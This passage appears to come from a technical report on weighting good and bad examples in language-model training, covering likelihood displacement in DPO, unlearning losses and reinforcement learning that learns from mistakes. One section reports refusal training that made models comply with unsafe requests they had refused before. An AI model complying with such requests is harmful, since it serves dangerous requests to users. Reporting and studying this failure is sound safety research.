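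| Share of answers that are good | Both kinds of label | Good labels + unlabeled (PU) | Bad labels + unlabeled (NU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

When 95% of answers are good, a random sample of 10,000 unlabeled answers is almost entirely good, so it gives a better picture of good answers than 100 labeled ones do. But it doesn't give the developer a clean sample of bad answers. This version of the argument from bits is more useful because it concerns how well a classifier performs. Both versions imply that the labels worth paying for are those for the rarer kind of answer.

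Niu and colleagues tried the methods with only five labeled bad examples. On artificial data, each method overtook the others almost exactly where the theory predicted. On nine benchmark datasets, more unlabeled data improved PU learning, but NU learning's errors just fluctuated. Niu and colleagues suggest that five bad examples may have been too few to learn from.

The table gives upper limits on error, so actual errors can be much lower. The comparison also leaves out a learner that uses all three kinds of data, which a sensible developer would want. Overall error is a poor target when bad answers are rare and serious. If 5% of answers are bad, a classifier that accepts everything has an error rate of only 5%.

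### Complaints and silence

A deployed chatbot's logs can look like data for NU learning, because some users press thumbs-down and most give no feedback. Suppose a log contains 100,000 answers, 5,000 of them bad, and users press thumbs-down on 500 of the bad ones. A developer who treats silence as approval labels the other 4,500 bad answers as good.

NU learning avoids this by treating the whole log as unlabeled. Suppose a classifier flags 8% of all logged answers and 80% of those that drew complaints. If 5% of answers are bad, it correctly flags 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% of the log. The other 4% it flags are good answers, and it misses the remaining bad answers, which make up 1% of the log. Its estimated error is therefore 4% + 1% = 5%.

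That calculation assumes that the answers users complain about are a random sample of all bad answers, and they almost certainly aren't. Users notice a needless refusal at once, but they may never discover that a confident medical claim was false, and they may enjoy being flattered. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of the answers that drew complaints but only 40% of all bad answers. It then correctly flags 2% of the log, wrongly flags 6% and misses 3%, so the true error is 9%, while the formula still gives 5%.

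The developer also has to know what share of answers is bad. Niu and colleagues assume this share is known and point to methods for estimating it, but having experts check a random sample of the log is probably the most reliable way. The experts would label both good and bad answers, including errors that no user reported. No published study seems to have tested NU learning on complaint logs from a language model.

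A related method has worked on preference data. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) train a model on a small number of labeled pairs and many single, unlabeled answers. They score each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens under the model being trained. From the labeled pairs, they estimate how these scores are distributed among chosen and rejected answers, and pick the threshold that would misclassify the fewest. They label the remaining answers good if they score above the threshold and bad if they score below it. Training starts on the labeled pairs alone and gradually shifts weight to the guessed labels.

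With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on 1% of UltraFeedback consistently outperformed strong alternatives trained on 10%. The labels were pairs, though, so the method always had both good and bad examples to start from. The unlabeled answers came from data meant for SFT, which people usually write or select for quality. Logged answers to users who gave no feedback would be a much less reliable source of good examples.

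Using a single threshold for all questions is also a strong assumption, because a rejected answer to an easy question can be better than a chosen answer to a hard one. And since the score is the model's own probability, a falsehood with a high probability can score above the threshold, and training can then make it even more likely.

### Near misses

A model can also learn more from some bad examples than from others. In 1970 the computer scientist Patrick Winston argued that a program learns a concept best from near misses, which are examples that fail in only one important respect. Salt water is a near miss for "chemical compound" because it looks like a reasonable answer but is a mixture. "Playing the piano" is also a wrong answer, but it doesn't help the learner with chemistry.

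Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested this on multiple-choice questions. They made two copies of a pretrained model, trained one to imitate correct answers and the other to imitate wrong ones, and scored each option by

$$\log p_{\text{good}}(y \mid x) - w \log p_{\text{bad}}(y \mid x).$$

The system picks the option with the highest score, and a wrong answer scores lower if the second copy assigns it a high probability. Because the copies are separate, the experimenters could change the number of bad examples without changing the good ones, which DPO doesn't allow.

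The main test used 6,615 training questions and 1,172 test questions from ARC, a benchmark of school science questions. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model got 60.0% right before training, 66.3% after SFT on correct answers, and 81.2% with the second copy added. Accuracy jumped by nearly 15 points when the number of bad examples went from 64 to 128, while doubling the number of good examples raised the SFT model's accuracy by less than one point on average. Accuracy rose in much the same way even when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the SFT copy with the untrained model, so that all the training was on wrong answers.

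The bad examples seem unlikely to have supplied the missing knowledge. On a question with four equally likely options, ruling out one wrong option gives 0.4 bits about the answer, while identifying the right one gives 2. The test also used different questions. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the pretrained model already contained the answers, and that the bad examples helped it distinguish them from wrong answers that sounded right.

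They also compared kinds of wrong answer. Wrong options from the same question worked best, ahead of wrong answers to other science questions. Even sentence endings from an unrelated benchmark, HellaSwag, brought accuracy to 70%, higher than SFT on correct answers. A model can't learn which substances are compounds from an ending about playing the piano, so part of the gain may come from the subtraction itself, which cancels out whatever makes a phrase likely after any question.

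On HellaSwag's own questions, accuracy rose from 84.7% with SFT to 96.3%. A language model wrote that benchmark's wrong endings, so the second copy could also have improved by learning to recognize machine-written text.

The result for $w$, the weight on the second copy, is the most relevant to the question of weighting. Accuracy rose as $w$ increased, and peaked when $w$ was about 0.9 to 1.0. Bad examples made a very large difference, but the best weight for them was still no higher than the weight for good ones. However, $w$ was used to score finished answers, so the result may not apply to a coefficient in training.

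The design is also hard to apply to open-ended text. The second copy learns to produce wrong answers, and the system only has to rank a few prewritten options. Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that generating text this way is hard, and suggest using the method to check answers instead.

In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) used near misses to train models that write full solutions to math problems. To produce convincing wrong solutions, they trained a model by reinforcement learning with the usual reward reversed. The reward was highest for solutions that were well presented and well argued but reached the wrong answer. In one example, their reward model gave such a solution 3.34, the correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13. The errors in ordinary wrong solutions were mostly faulty logic, while those in the convincing ones were more often a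 false fact or a misused theorem in an otherwise coherent argument.

They then took three models that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained them further with DPO, with each model's own correct solutions as the chosen answers. The averages below cover seven benchmarks, five of them in mathematics:

| Model | Reinforcement learning only | DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | DPO with convincing wrong solutions |
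|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

(The averages that Di and colleagues print are lower, because they divide the sum of seven scores by eight.)

Training on convincing wrong solutions worked better than training on ordinary ones for all three models, but the gain over reinforcement learning alone was only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The larger Qwen model improved from 11.0 to 14.7 on AIME 2024 but got worse on three of the other benchmarks. Ordinary wrong solutions lowered the average every time. So the choice of bad examples mattered more than having them at all, and giving the ordinary ones more weight would probably have lowered the average further.

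These results seem compatible with the earlier finding that DPO works best when the rejected answer is clearly worse than the chosen one. A convincing wrong solution resembles a correct one in style and structure, but it is clearly worse because its answer is wrong. The pairs that did badly in earlier experiments had answers of similar quality. Resemblance can still cause problems, because training a model to avoid one answer can also make a similar one less likely.

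Near misses are also easy to mislabel. Di and colleagues trained a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. Its average on the five math benchmarks rose from 33.3 to 34.5 when rejected solutions had to be wrong, but fell to 27.0 without that requirement. In mathematics, a program can enforce the requirement by comparing final answers. For medical advice or a news summary, someone has to notice the one false claim in an otherwise excellent answer, and the more instructive the near miss, the more likely they are to label it good.

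## Where the probability taken from a bad answer goes

Cheng's case for training on bad answers depends on good answers getting a growing share of the probability taken from bad ones. For a single token, we can calculate that most of this probability goes to tokens that were already likely, whether or not they are good.

### The gradient for one token

A language model gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits $z$ into probabilities:

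$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

SFT raises the log-probability of a good token $g$, which equals $z_g - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The derivative is $1-p_g$ for the token's own logit and $-p_j$ for the logit of any other token $j$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_g = \eta(1-p_g), \qquad \Delta z_j = -\eta\,p_j.$$

Lowering the log-probability of a bad token $b$ reverses the signs:

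$$\Delta z_b = -\eta(1-p_b), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\,p_j.$$

A developer could also penalize the probability $p_b$ itself instead of its logarithm. That multiplies every change by $p_b$:

$$\Delta z_b = -\eta\,p_b(1-p_b), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\,p_b\,p_j.$$

Take a bad token at 60%, a good one at 30% and another at 10%, and penalize the bad token's probability with $\eta = 1$:

| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
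|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 60% | −0.24 | 50% |
| Good | 30% | +0.18 | 38% |
| Other | 10% | +0.06 | 11% |

The good token gets most of the freed probability, as Cheng would expect. If the 30% token is instead a second mistake and the good token is the one at 10%, the update is the same, because the formula doesn't depend on which tokens are good. The second mistake rises to 38% and the good token only to 11%, so the total probability of a mistake falls from 90% to just under 89%.

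Training can still eventually lead the model to a good answer if it also penalizes the second mistake. On-policy training with accurate labels will do this, because the second mistake appears more often in the model's training samples as it becomes more likely. Training on a fixed dataset that contains only the first mistake won't correct the second.

### When the push doesn't fade

The two kinds of penalty differ most when the bad token is already rare. This table shows how far each one lowers the bad token's logit in a step with $\eta = 1$:

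| Probability of the bad token | Penalty on probability | Penalty on log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.999 |

As a token becomes less likely, a penalty on its probability weakens, while a penalty on its log-probability gets stronger. In *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) blame this second feedback for the collapse of models trained to lower log-probabilities. SFT has the opposite feedback, because the push on a good token, $1-p_g$, shrinks as the token becomes more likely.

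With on-policy sampling, where the training samples come from the model itself, the log-probability penalty also fades as the bad token becomes rare. If the model writes the bad token 0.1% of the time, training penalizes it in only 0.1% of samples, so on average penalizing its log-probability has the same effect as penalizing its probability. In a fixed dataset, the bad token appears equally often no matter how rarely the model now writes it.

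DPO works with log-probabilities, but it scales each update by a factor that shrinks as the gap between the two answers widens. This factor depends on how much the gap has changed since the start of training, so at first it does nothing to protect a bad answer that was already rare. It also limits updates poorly when the two answers are nearly identical. Mao and colleagues give the example of a chosen answer containing "3 + 5 = 8" and a rejected one containing "3 + 5 = 7". Suppose the two digits were equally likely at the start, and the model now gives the 8 a probability of 80% and the 7 a probability of 5%. The log-probabilities differ by 2.8, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the factor has only dropped from 0.50 to 0.43, so training still pushes down the wrong answer almost as strongly as at the start.

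### The squeezing effect

Penalizing a rare token can make good tokens less likely too. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 70%, a good one 20%, another 9.9% and the bad one 0.1%. Here is one step with $\eta = 1$ on the bad token's log-probability:

| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 70% | +0.70 | 79.9% |
| Good | 20% | +0.20 | 13.9% |
| Other | 9.9% | +0.10 | 6.2% |
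| Bad | 0.1% | −1.00 | 0.02% |

The bad token's probability was only 0.1%, yet the most likely token gained ten percentage points, nearly all of them from the two unpenalized tokens. Penalizing the bad token's probability instead would have raised the most likely token's probability only to 70.01%.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. For a small step, a token gains only if its probability is above

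$$\sum_{k \neq b} p_k^2 \;-\; p_b(1-p_b),$$

which is 54% in this example. In the earlier example, with the bad token at 60%, the threshold was below zero, so both of the other tokens gained. The most likely remaining token always gains, because the sum of squares can't exceed the largest of the probabilities. Everything else tends to lose when the distribution has one high peak, which is common in pretrained models, and when the bad token is rare.

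Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers can fall during DPO training, as several groups had observed. They also tracked many variations on those answers, and none became more likely. They argue that the probability had gone to the text the model was already most likely to write, which can mean repeating the same phrases. The effect should be worst when people or other models wrote the answers, since the model in training may give the rejected ones very low probability from the start. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar diagnosis for models that handle images as well as text. It attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already avoids, and finds that DPO's brake often fails to limit their effect.

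This is a problem for giving extra weight to the worst answers. A well-behaved model already assigns a tiny probability to a poison recipe. A heavy, fixed penalty on the recipe's log-probability can remove little more probability, but it can still distort everything else the model might say.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied likelihood displacement, a fall in the preferred answer's probability, in about the simplest setting possible. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They first ran SFT on the preferred tokens, then trained with DPO on a single prompt and a single pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

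| Model | Preferred over | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | Variants of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma, 2 billion | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

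When Llama 3 shifts probability from "Yes" to "yes", the user gets the same answer, and Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign. They call it catastrophic when the probability goes to a much worse answer, such as "Yes" from a model trained to say "No".

Ren and Sutherland had suggested that squeezing causes likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues object that it can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also pushes the preferred token up. Suppose answers are one token long and the two log-probability updates from the start of this section have equal coefficients. Raising the good token subtracts $\eta p_j$ from the logit of every other token $j$, and lowering the bad one adds $\eta p_j$ back. Together, the updates raise the good token's logit by $\eta$, lower the bad token's by $\eta$, and leave the other logits unchanged. The good token should therefore become more likely,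 but in the experiments it became much less likely.

The cancellation depends on equal coefficients, so weighting bad examples more heavily breaks it. If the bad token counts $w$ times as much as the good one, the other logits rise by $\eta(w-1)p_j$, and squeezing returns. In the four-token example, the good token still gains probability when $w$ is 2, but for small steps it starts to lose probability when $w$ passes about 3.4. In longer answers, the two pushes may not cancel even with equal coefficients, because they come after different words.

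The calculation also assumes that the model's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed, but in a real network, training changes it. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$, and has another list for each token, its unembedding $W_j$. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_g - W_b$, so a token's logit rises if its unembedding points the same way. This can be very different from the direction of $W_g$, the good token's unembedding.

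In a made-up example, each word has two coordinates, the first for how negative it is and the second for how plain. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which points toward less negative, plainer words. A step equal to that difference leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" started at 85%, 10% and 5%, they end up at 69%, 1% and 30%. The DPO loss has improved, since "No" is now much further ahead of "Never". But because the step away from "Never" also favors less negative words, "Yes" has become more likely and "No" less likely.

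### A score that predicts the fall

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that they call the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2,$$

which compares the overlap between the two answers with the chosen answer's overlap with itself. A higher score means that the model represents the answers as more alike, and the theory predicts a larger fall.

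To test this, they ranked the pairs in a dataset by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the ranking perfectly matched the size of the fall in the chosen answers' probability for every model. Chosen answers became more likely in the lowest-scoring group and much less likely in the highest-scoring group. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of the two final embeddings, did not predict the fall.

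How similar two answers look on the page doesn't determine whether they interfere with each other. Pairs with a long rejected answer tend to score high, because hidden embeddings in current models nearly always point in broadly similar directions and a longer answer adds more of them.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The most worrying result in *Unintentional Unalignment* comes from an attempt to make models safer. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most dangerous requests and had each write two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labeled whether each answer was a refusal. Refusals were preferred over other answers, and a reward model broke ties. The researchers then trained the models on these pairs with DPO, without trying to preserve helpfulness.

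The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. The models had started to comply with requests they used to refuse.

The reason seems to be that both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training on those pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much as it had been taught to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability moved to compliant answers. Pairs of harmful answers also contributed. The refusal rate dropped whether the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of non-refusals.

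The models had written these answers themselves, so displacement can happen even with on-policy data. Most of the "rejected" answers were refusals that a safety team would have been happy with. Razin and colleagues don't claim displacement always happens, and they point out that DPO has worked well for many models. In their experiments, training on SORRY-Bench's "gold" answers, which came from a varied set of other models and had human labels, caused no displacement and no loss of refusals.

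### A milder form in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids some of these problems because the model writes its own answers and a program labels each one. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) still reports a weaker version in GRPO, called lazy likelihood displacement. An update that should favor correct answers makes them only slightly more likely, or even less likely.

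The researchers tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics. For each question, a model wrote eight answers, and the researchers kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. They made one GRPO update on a single question, measured the change in the log-probability of its correct answers, and reset the model before the next question. On many questions, the correct answers barely gained probability, and some lost it. When the researchers removed the penalties on wrong answers, the gains were often several times larger.

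Most of the wrong answers on the affected questions were nearly right. Some were correct until a late mistake, and others had the right result in the wrong format. Penalizing every token in such an answer also penalizes the sound reasoning it shares with correct answers.

The penalties did more good than harm in full training runs, where a model trained only on its correct answers scored 1.3% lower on average than one trained with ordinary GRPO. The probability of the sampled correct answers evidently doesn't fully measure how well a model solves new problems. Deng and colleagues therefore kept the penalties and weakened them only on the tokens that did most to hold back correct answers. This improved results for models with up to 3 billion parameters.

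### Anchors and filters

The simplest fix is to add an SFT term on the chosen answer. This term increases the loss whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely, whereas the gap in DPO does not. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals. But it adds a coefficient to tune, and Mao and colleagues report that methods with such a term are more stable on mathematics but do poorly on several popular chat benchmarks.

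In the refusal experiment, filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. The drawback is that 95% of the data goes unused. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more than that lowered the refusal rate. The researchers haven't tested whether filtering also improves general chat ability, where the discarded pairs might be useful.

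Ren and Sutherland proposed another fix, which is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so DPO's penalty no longer falls on very unlikely text. They report better alignment, although the method failed in a later test on another model.

DPO's built-in KL penalty isn't enough to keep the model close to where it started. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss also fits a different objective, which penalizes drift only on the answers in the dataset. The loss therefore doesn't measure drift on any other answer. For an answer whose probability has changed by a factor of $t$, the KL penalty is proportional to $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. Under the second objective, if some answer outside the dataset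 earns at least as high a reward as any in it, the best possible model cuts every answer in the dataset, including the chosen ones, to 37% of its original probability or less.

### Losses that let go of a bad answer

A different approach is to make the penalty fade. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, removed the chosen answer from the DPO loss, which leaves

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \rho(y)^{\beta}\right),$$

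where $\rho(y)$ is again the bad answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. Unlike a plain penalty on log-probability, this loss can't fall below zero. The push equals that of the plain penalty multiplied by

$$\frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1+\rho^{\beta}},$$

which is 1 at the start and approaches 0 as the answer disappears. How quickly it fades depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become a thousand times rarer still gets 67% of the original push, and one that has become ten billion times rarer gets 18%. (That is less extreme than it sounds. A 100-token answer becomes ten billion times rarer if each token's probability falls by about a fifth.)

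Zhang and colleagues designed the loss for unlearning, which means making a model forget part of its training data. They tested it on 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on all of the authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. Forgetting counted as successful if a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model's behavior on questions about those authors from that of a model never trained on them.

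When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, the plain penalty did best after six steps, but the model later ended up writing gibberish. With 10% to forget, only the fading loss combined with an SFT term on the remaining authors passed the test while keeping most of the model's general ability. To forget 50% and 90%, the researchers gave that SFT term coefficients of 5 and 12, against 1 for the penalty. Unlearning isn't alignment, but the good examples needed the larger coefficient even in a task meant to remove bad ones.

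The successful model answered questions about forgotten authors with fluent sentences containing the wrong facts. These answers pass the test because a model that had never seen those authors would also guess. But in an assistant, a confident falsehood would be a poor replacement for whatever the developer wanted to remove.

With the loss from Mao and colleagues, the push fades faster. Once a rejected token falls below its original probability, the push on it shrinks in proportion to its probability, so a token at a tenth of its original probability gets a tenth of the original push. The loss doesn't need pairs or a value for $\beta$. In tests on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it roughly matched the best existing methods on two chat benchmarks, and the models lost less ability on four reasoning benchmarks.

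Pipano and colleagues kept the pairs but replaced the KL penalty with one proportional to $(\log t)^2$, which is lowest when an answer's probability hasn't changed. Their method, SquaredPO, behaves like DPO with a $\beta$ that grows as an answer becomes rarer. With $\beta = 0.01$, if a rejected answer's probability falls to a thousandth of its starting value while the chosen answer's stays the same, DPO's factor drops only from 0.5 to 0.48, but SquaredPO's is practically zero.

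They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass through the data kept falling in each of the next three passes. Under SquaredPO, only 4.21% did. The table shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred each trained model's summaries to those of the original model:

| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
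| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from training too long, but it hardly improved on the original model. DPO stopped after one pass did at least as well and scored very slightly higher on two general chat benchmarks. Chosen answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less. The condition Pipano and colleagues derived is necessary for preventing displacement, but they haven't shown that it is sufficient.

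### Gating answers and reweighting tokens

Two other methods from 2026 weaken the penalty selectively. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected answer's term by a gate,

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens. The gate is about 0.99 when the average token has a probability of 20%, 0.5 at 10% and 0.02 at 2%. The penalty therefore stays near full strength for bad answers that the model might well write, and nearly vanishes for those it already avoids.

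They compared methods on Pythia-410M, a small model, using Anthropic's preference data. The figures below are changes in log-probability, except for the last column, which is the growth in the gap between the chosen and rejected answers:

| Method | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
| DPO after SFT on both answers | −12.20 | −20.27 | 8.86 |
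| IPO, which sets a target for the gap | −0.95 | −7.82 | 8.48 |
| Cal-DPO, which sets a target for the implied reward | +1.03 | −3.02 | 7.77 |
| Gated DPO | +1.17 | −1.42 | 8.48 |

DPO opened the widest gap between the chosen and rejected answers, but it made the chosen ones far less likely. Ren and Sutherland's extra SFT did not lessen that drop here. Adding the gate made the chosen answers more likely instead, though it also narrowed the gap. Cal-DPO, an older method without a gate, achieved nearly the same result.

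Healthier probabilities don't necessarily lead to better answers. Mouiche and Bahi had two judge models compare answers to 30 prompts, and the gated versions won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time. The advantage was consistent, but 30 prompts is a small test, and the researchers left standard benchmarks for future work.

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) weights each token separately, because a rejected answer usually contains a good deal that is right. For each rejected token, it compares the update that would make the token more likely with the update that would make the chosen answer more likely. If the two point in the same direction, penalizing the token would also make the chosen answer less likely, so the token gets a lower weight. Every weight falls between 0.27 and 0.73, compared with 1 in standard DPO, so GAW-PO weakens the penalty on every rejected token. It still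 did better on average.

The experiments started from the SFT version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, used about 209,000 training pairs, and averaged scores across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. SFT alone scored 39.86, DPO 41.02 and GAW-PO 41.99. Random or uniform weights with the same mean did worse than GAW-PO's weights, so the gain didn't come just from a weaker penalty. GAW-PO scored lower than DPO on one benchmark of difficult science questions, 29.76 to 33.26.

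The difference was much larger with a low $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the reference model. DPO did best at around 0.02 and lost almost all its ability at 0.002, where GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.82. Calculating the weights took about 63 GPU hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but a developer only has to do it once for each dataset.

### Do newer models still show it?

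OLMo 3, released in 2025, collapsed under DPO at low $\beta$, which suggests that newer models still have the problem. But that experiment measured benchmark scores, not the probability of the chosen answers. Direct measurements of that probability vary widely. When Mouiche and Bahi tested DPO on Anthropic's data, it lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B, an older model of about the same size. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen answers became more likely. The effect therefore depends on the combination of model and data, and neither the model's age nor its size predicts it well.

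The language models in these experiments have at most 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models, whose developers rarely publish such measurements. Any developer can easily check for the effect by recording the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately during training.

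## Experiments on reasoning, where answers can be checked

Good and bad examples are easiest to compare in mathematics and programming, because a program can label every answer. The best-known result is that a model can get better at mathematics by learning only from its mistakes. Later experiments partly confirm this, but the benefit depends on the base model, the length of training and how many attempts the model gets at each problem.

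### Learning only from mistakes

Zhu and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of high-school competition questions. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. One copy of the model learned only from its correct solutions and another only from its incorrect ones. Two more copies learned from both, one with PPO and the other with GRPO, which are standard algorithms.

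The researchers measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and Pass@256 shows whether the model can find the answer at all in 256 attempts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH's test problems (the last row is a weighted method, explained below):

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
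| None (base model) | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Good examples only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Bad examples only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| Good examples weighted by 0.1 | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 |

Training on bad examples alone raised first-attempt accuracy by 12.5 points, almost as much as PPO did, and the model could still solve as many problems within 256 attempts (Pass@256) as before. Training on good examples alone raised first-attempt accuracy by 10.9 points but lowered Pass@256 by 5.7 points, because making the sampled correct solutions more likely made other correct solutions less likely.

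On two harder sets of competition problems, the model trained only on good examples did better on the first attempt than the one trained only on bad examples. It got 11.6% right on AIME 2025, compared with 10.0%, and 62.6% on AMC23, compared with 60.9%. At Pass@256 on AIME 2025, the bad-only model scored 53.3% and GRPO scored 50.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

Small gaps at high k are generally unreliable. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tested nine public models for a pattern often reported after reinforcement learning, in which the trained model beats its base model on the first attempt but falls behind after many. Only one model met the paper's statistical criterion, and only narrowly. None did after correction for multiple comparisons. The gap between PPO's 96.3 and the base model's 96.9 therefore means little, but the 5.7-point loss from training on good examples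 alone is harder to dismiss.

The second model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length before it answers, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode off. Training on bad examples alone raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO's 93.9% and close to the 94.5% it scores with the mode on. Training on good examples alone brought no improvement. The model evidently had the ability already, and penalizing its mistakes was enough to bring it out.

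### A tenth of the weight for good examples

Training on bad examples alone kept solutions varied but could fall slightly behind on the first attempt. To get a better balance of accuracy and variety, Zhu and colleagues added the good examples back with a small coefficient. They call the method weighted REINFORCE, after the simplest reinforcement learning algorithm, which multiplies each answer's update by its reward. For each problem, it maximizes

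$$\lambda \Pr(\text{correct}) - \Pr(\text{incorrect}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

Since the two probabilities add up to one, $\lambda$ affects the direction of training only because each update uses a small sample of solutions.

Weighted REINFORCE tied with PPO for the best Pass@1 on MATH, and on AIME 2025 it solved 17 of the 30 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 15 for GRPO. Its performance also held up over long training, whereas performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on bad examples alone. But Zhu and colleagues report results for only one value of $\lambda$ and no run with $\lambda = 1$, which would be ordinary REINFORCE. PPO and GRPO also had a KL penalty, which the runs trained on only good or only bad examples lacked. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from the weighting.

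A coefficient of 0.1 is also less extreme than it sounds. If the model gets 75% of its solutions right, plain REINFORCE effectively weights good and bad examples 3:1. Multiplying the weight on good examples by 0.1 changes the ratio to 3:10. If the model gets 10 in 11 right, the ratio with the coefficient is 1:1.

### The same experiment on other base models

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three base models. They used a different set of math problems, DAPO-Math, and trained for 300 steps. Their standard method was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that learns from both kinds of example and improved all three models. Training on one kind alone went much less well:

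| Base model | Good examples only | Bad examples only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Stopped reasoning and guessed answers | No steady progress, some garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse |

We would expect this garbled text if penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens until some of it reached irrelevant ones. Still, training the DeepSeek model on bad examples alone gave higher scores on new problems than training it on good examples alone, though it gave lower scores on the training problems.

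Tang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both good and bad examples, multiplying the weight of one or the other by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. The ratio between the two weights mattered much more than their absolute size. More weight on good examples made training scores rise faster but narrowed the range of solutions, and more weight on bad examples did the reverse. Validation results were best when bad examples counted twice as much as good ones.

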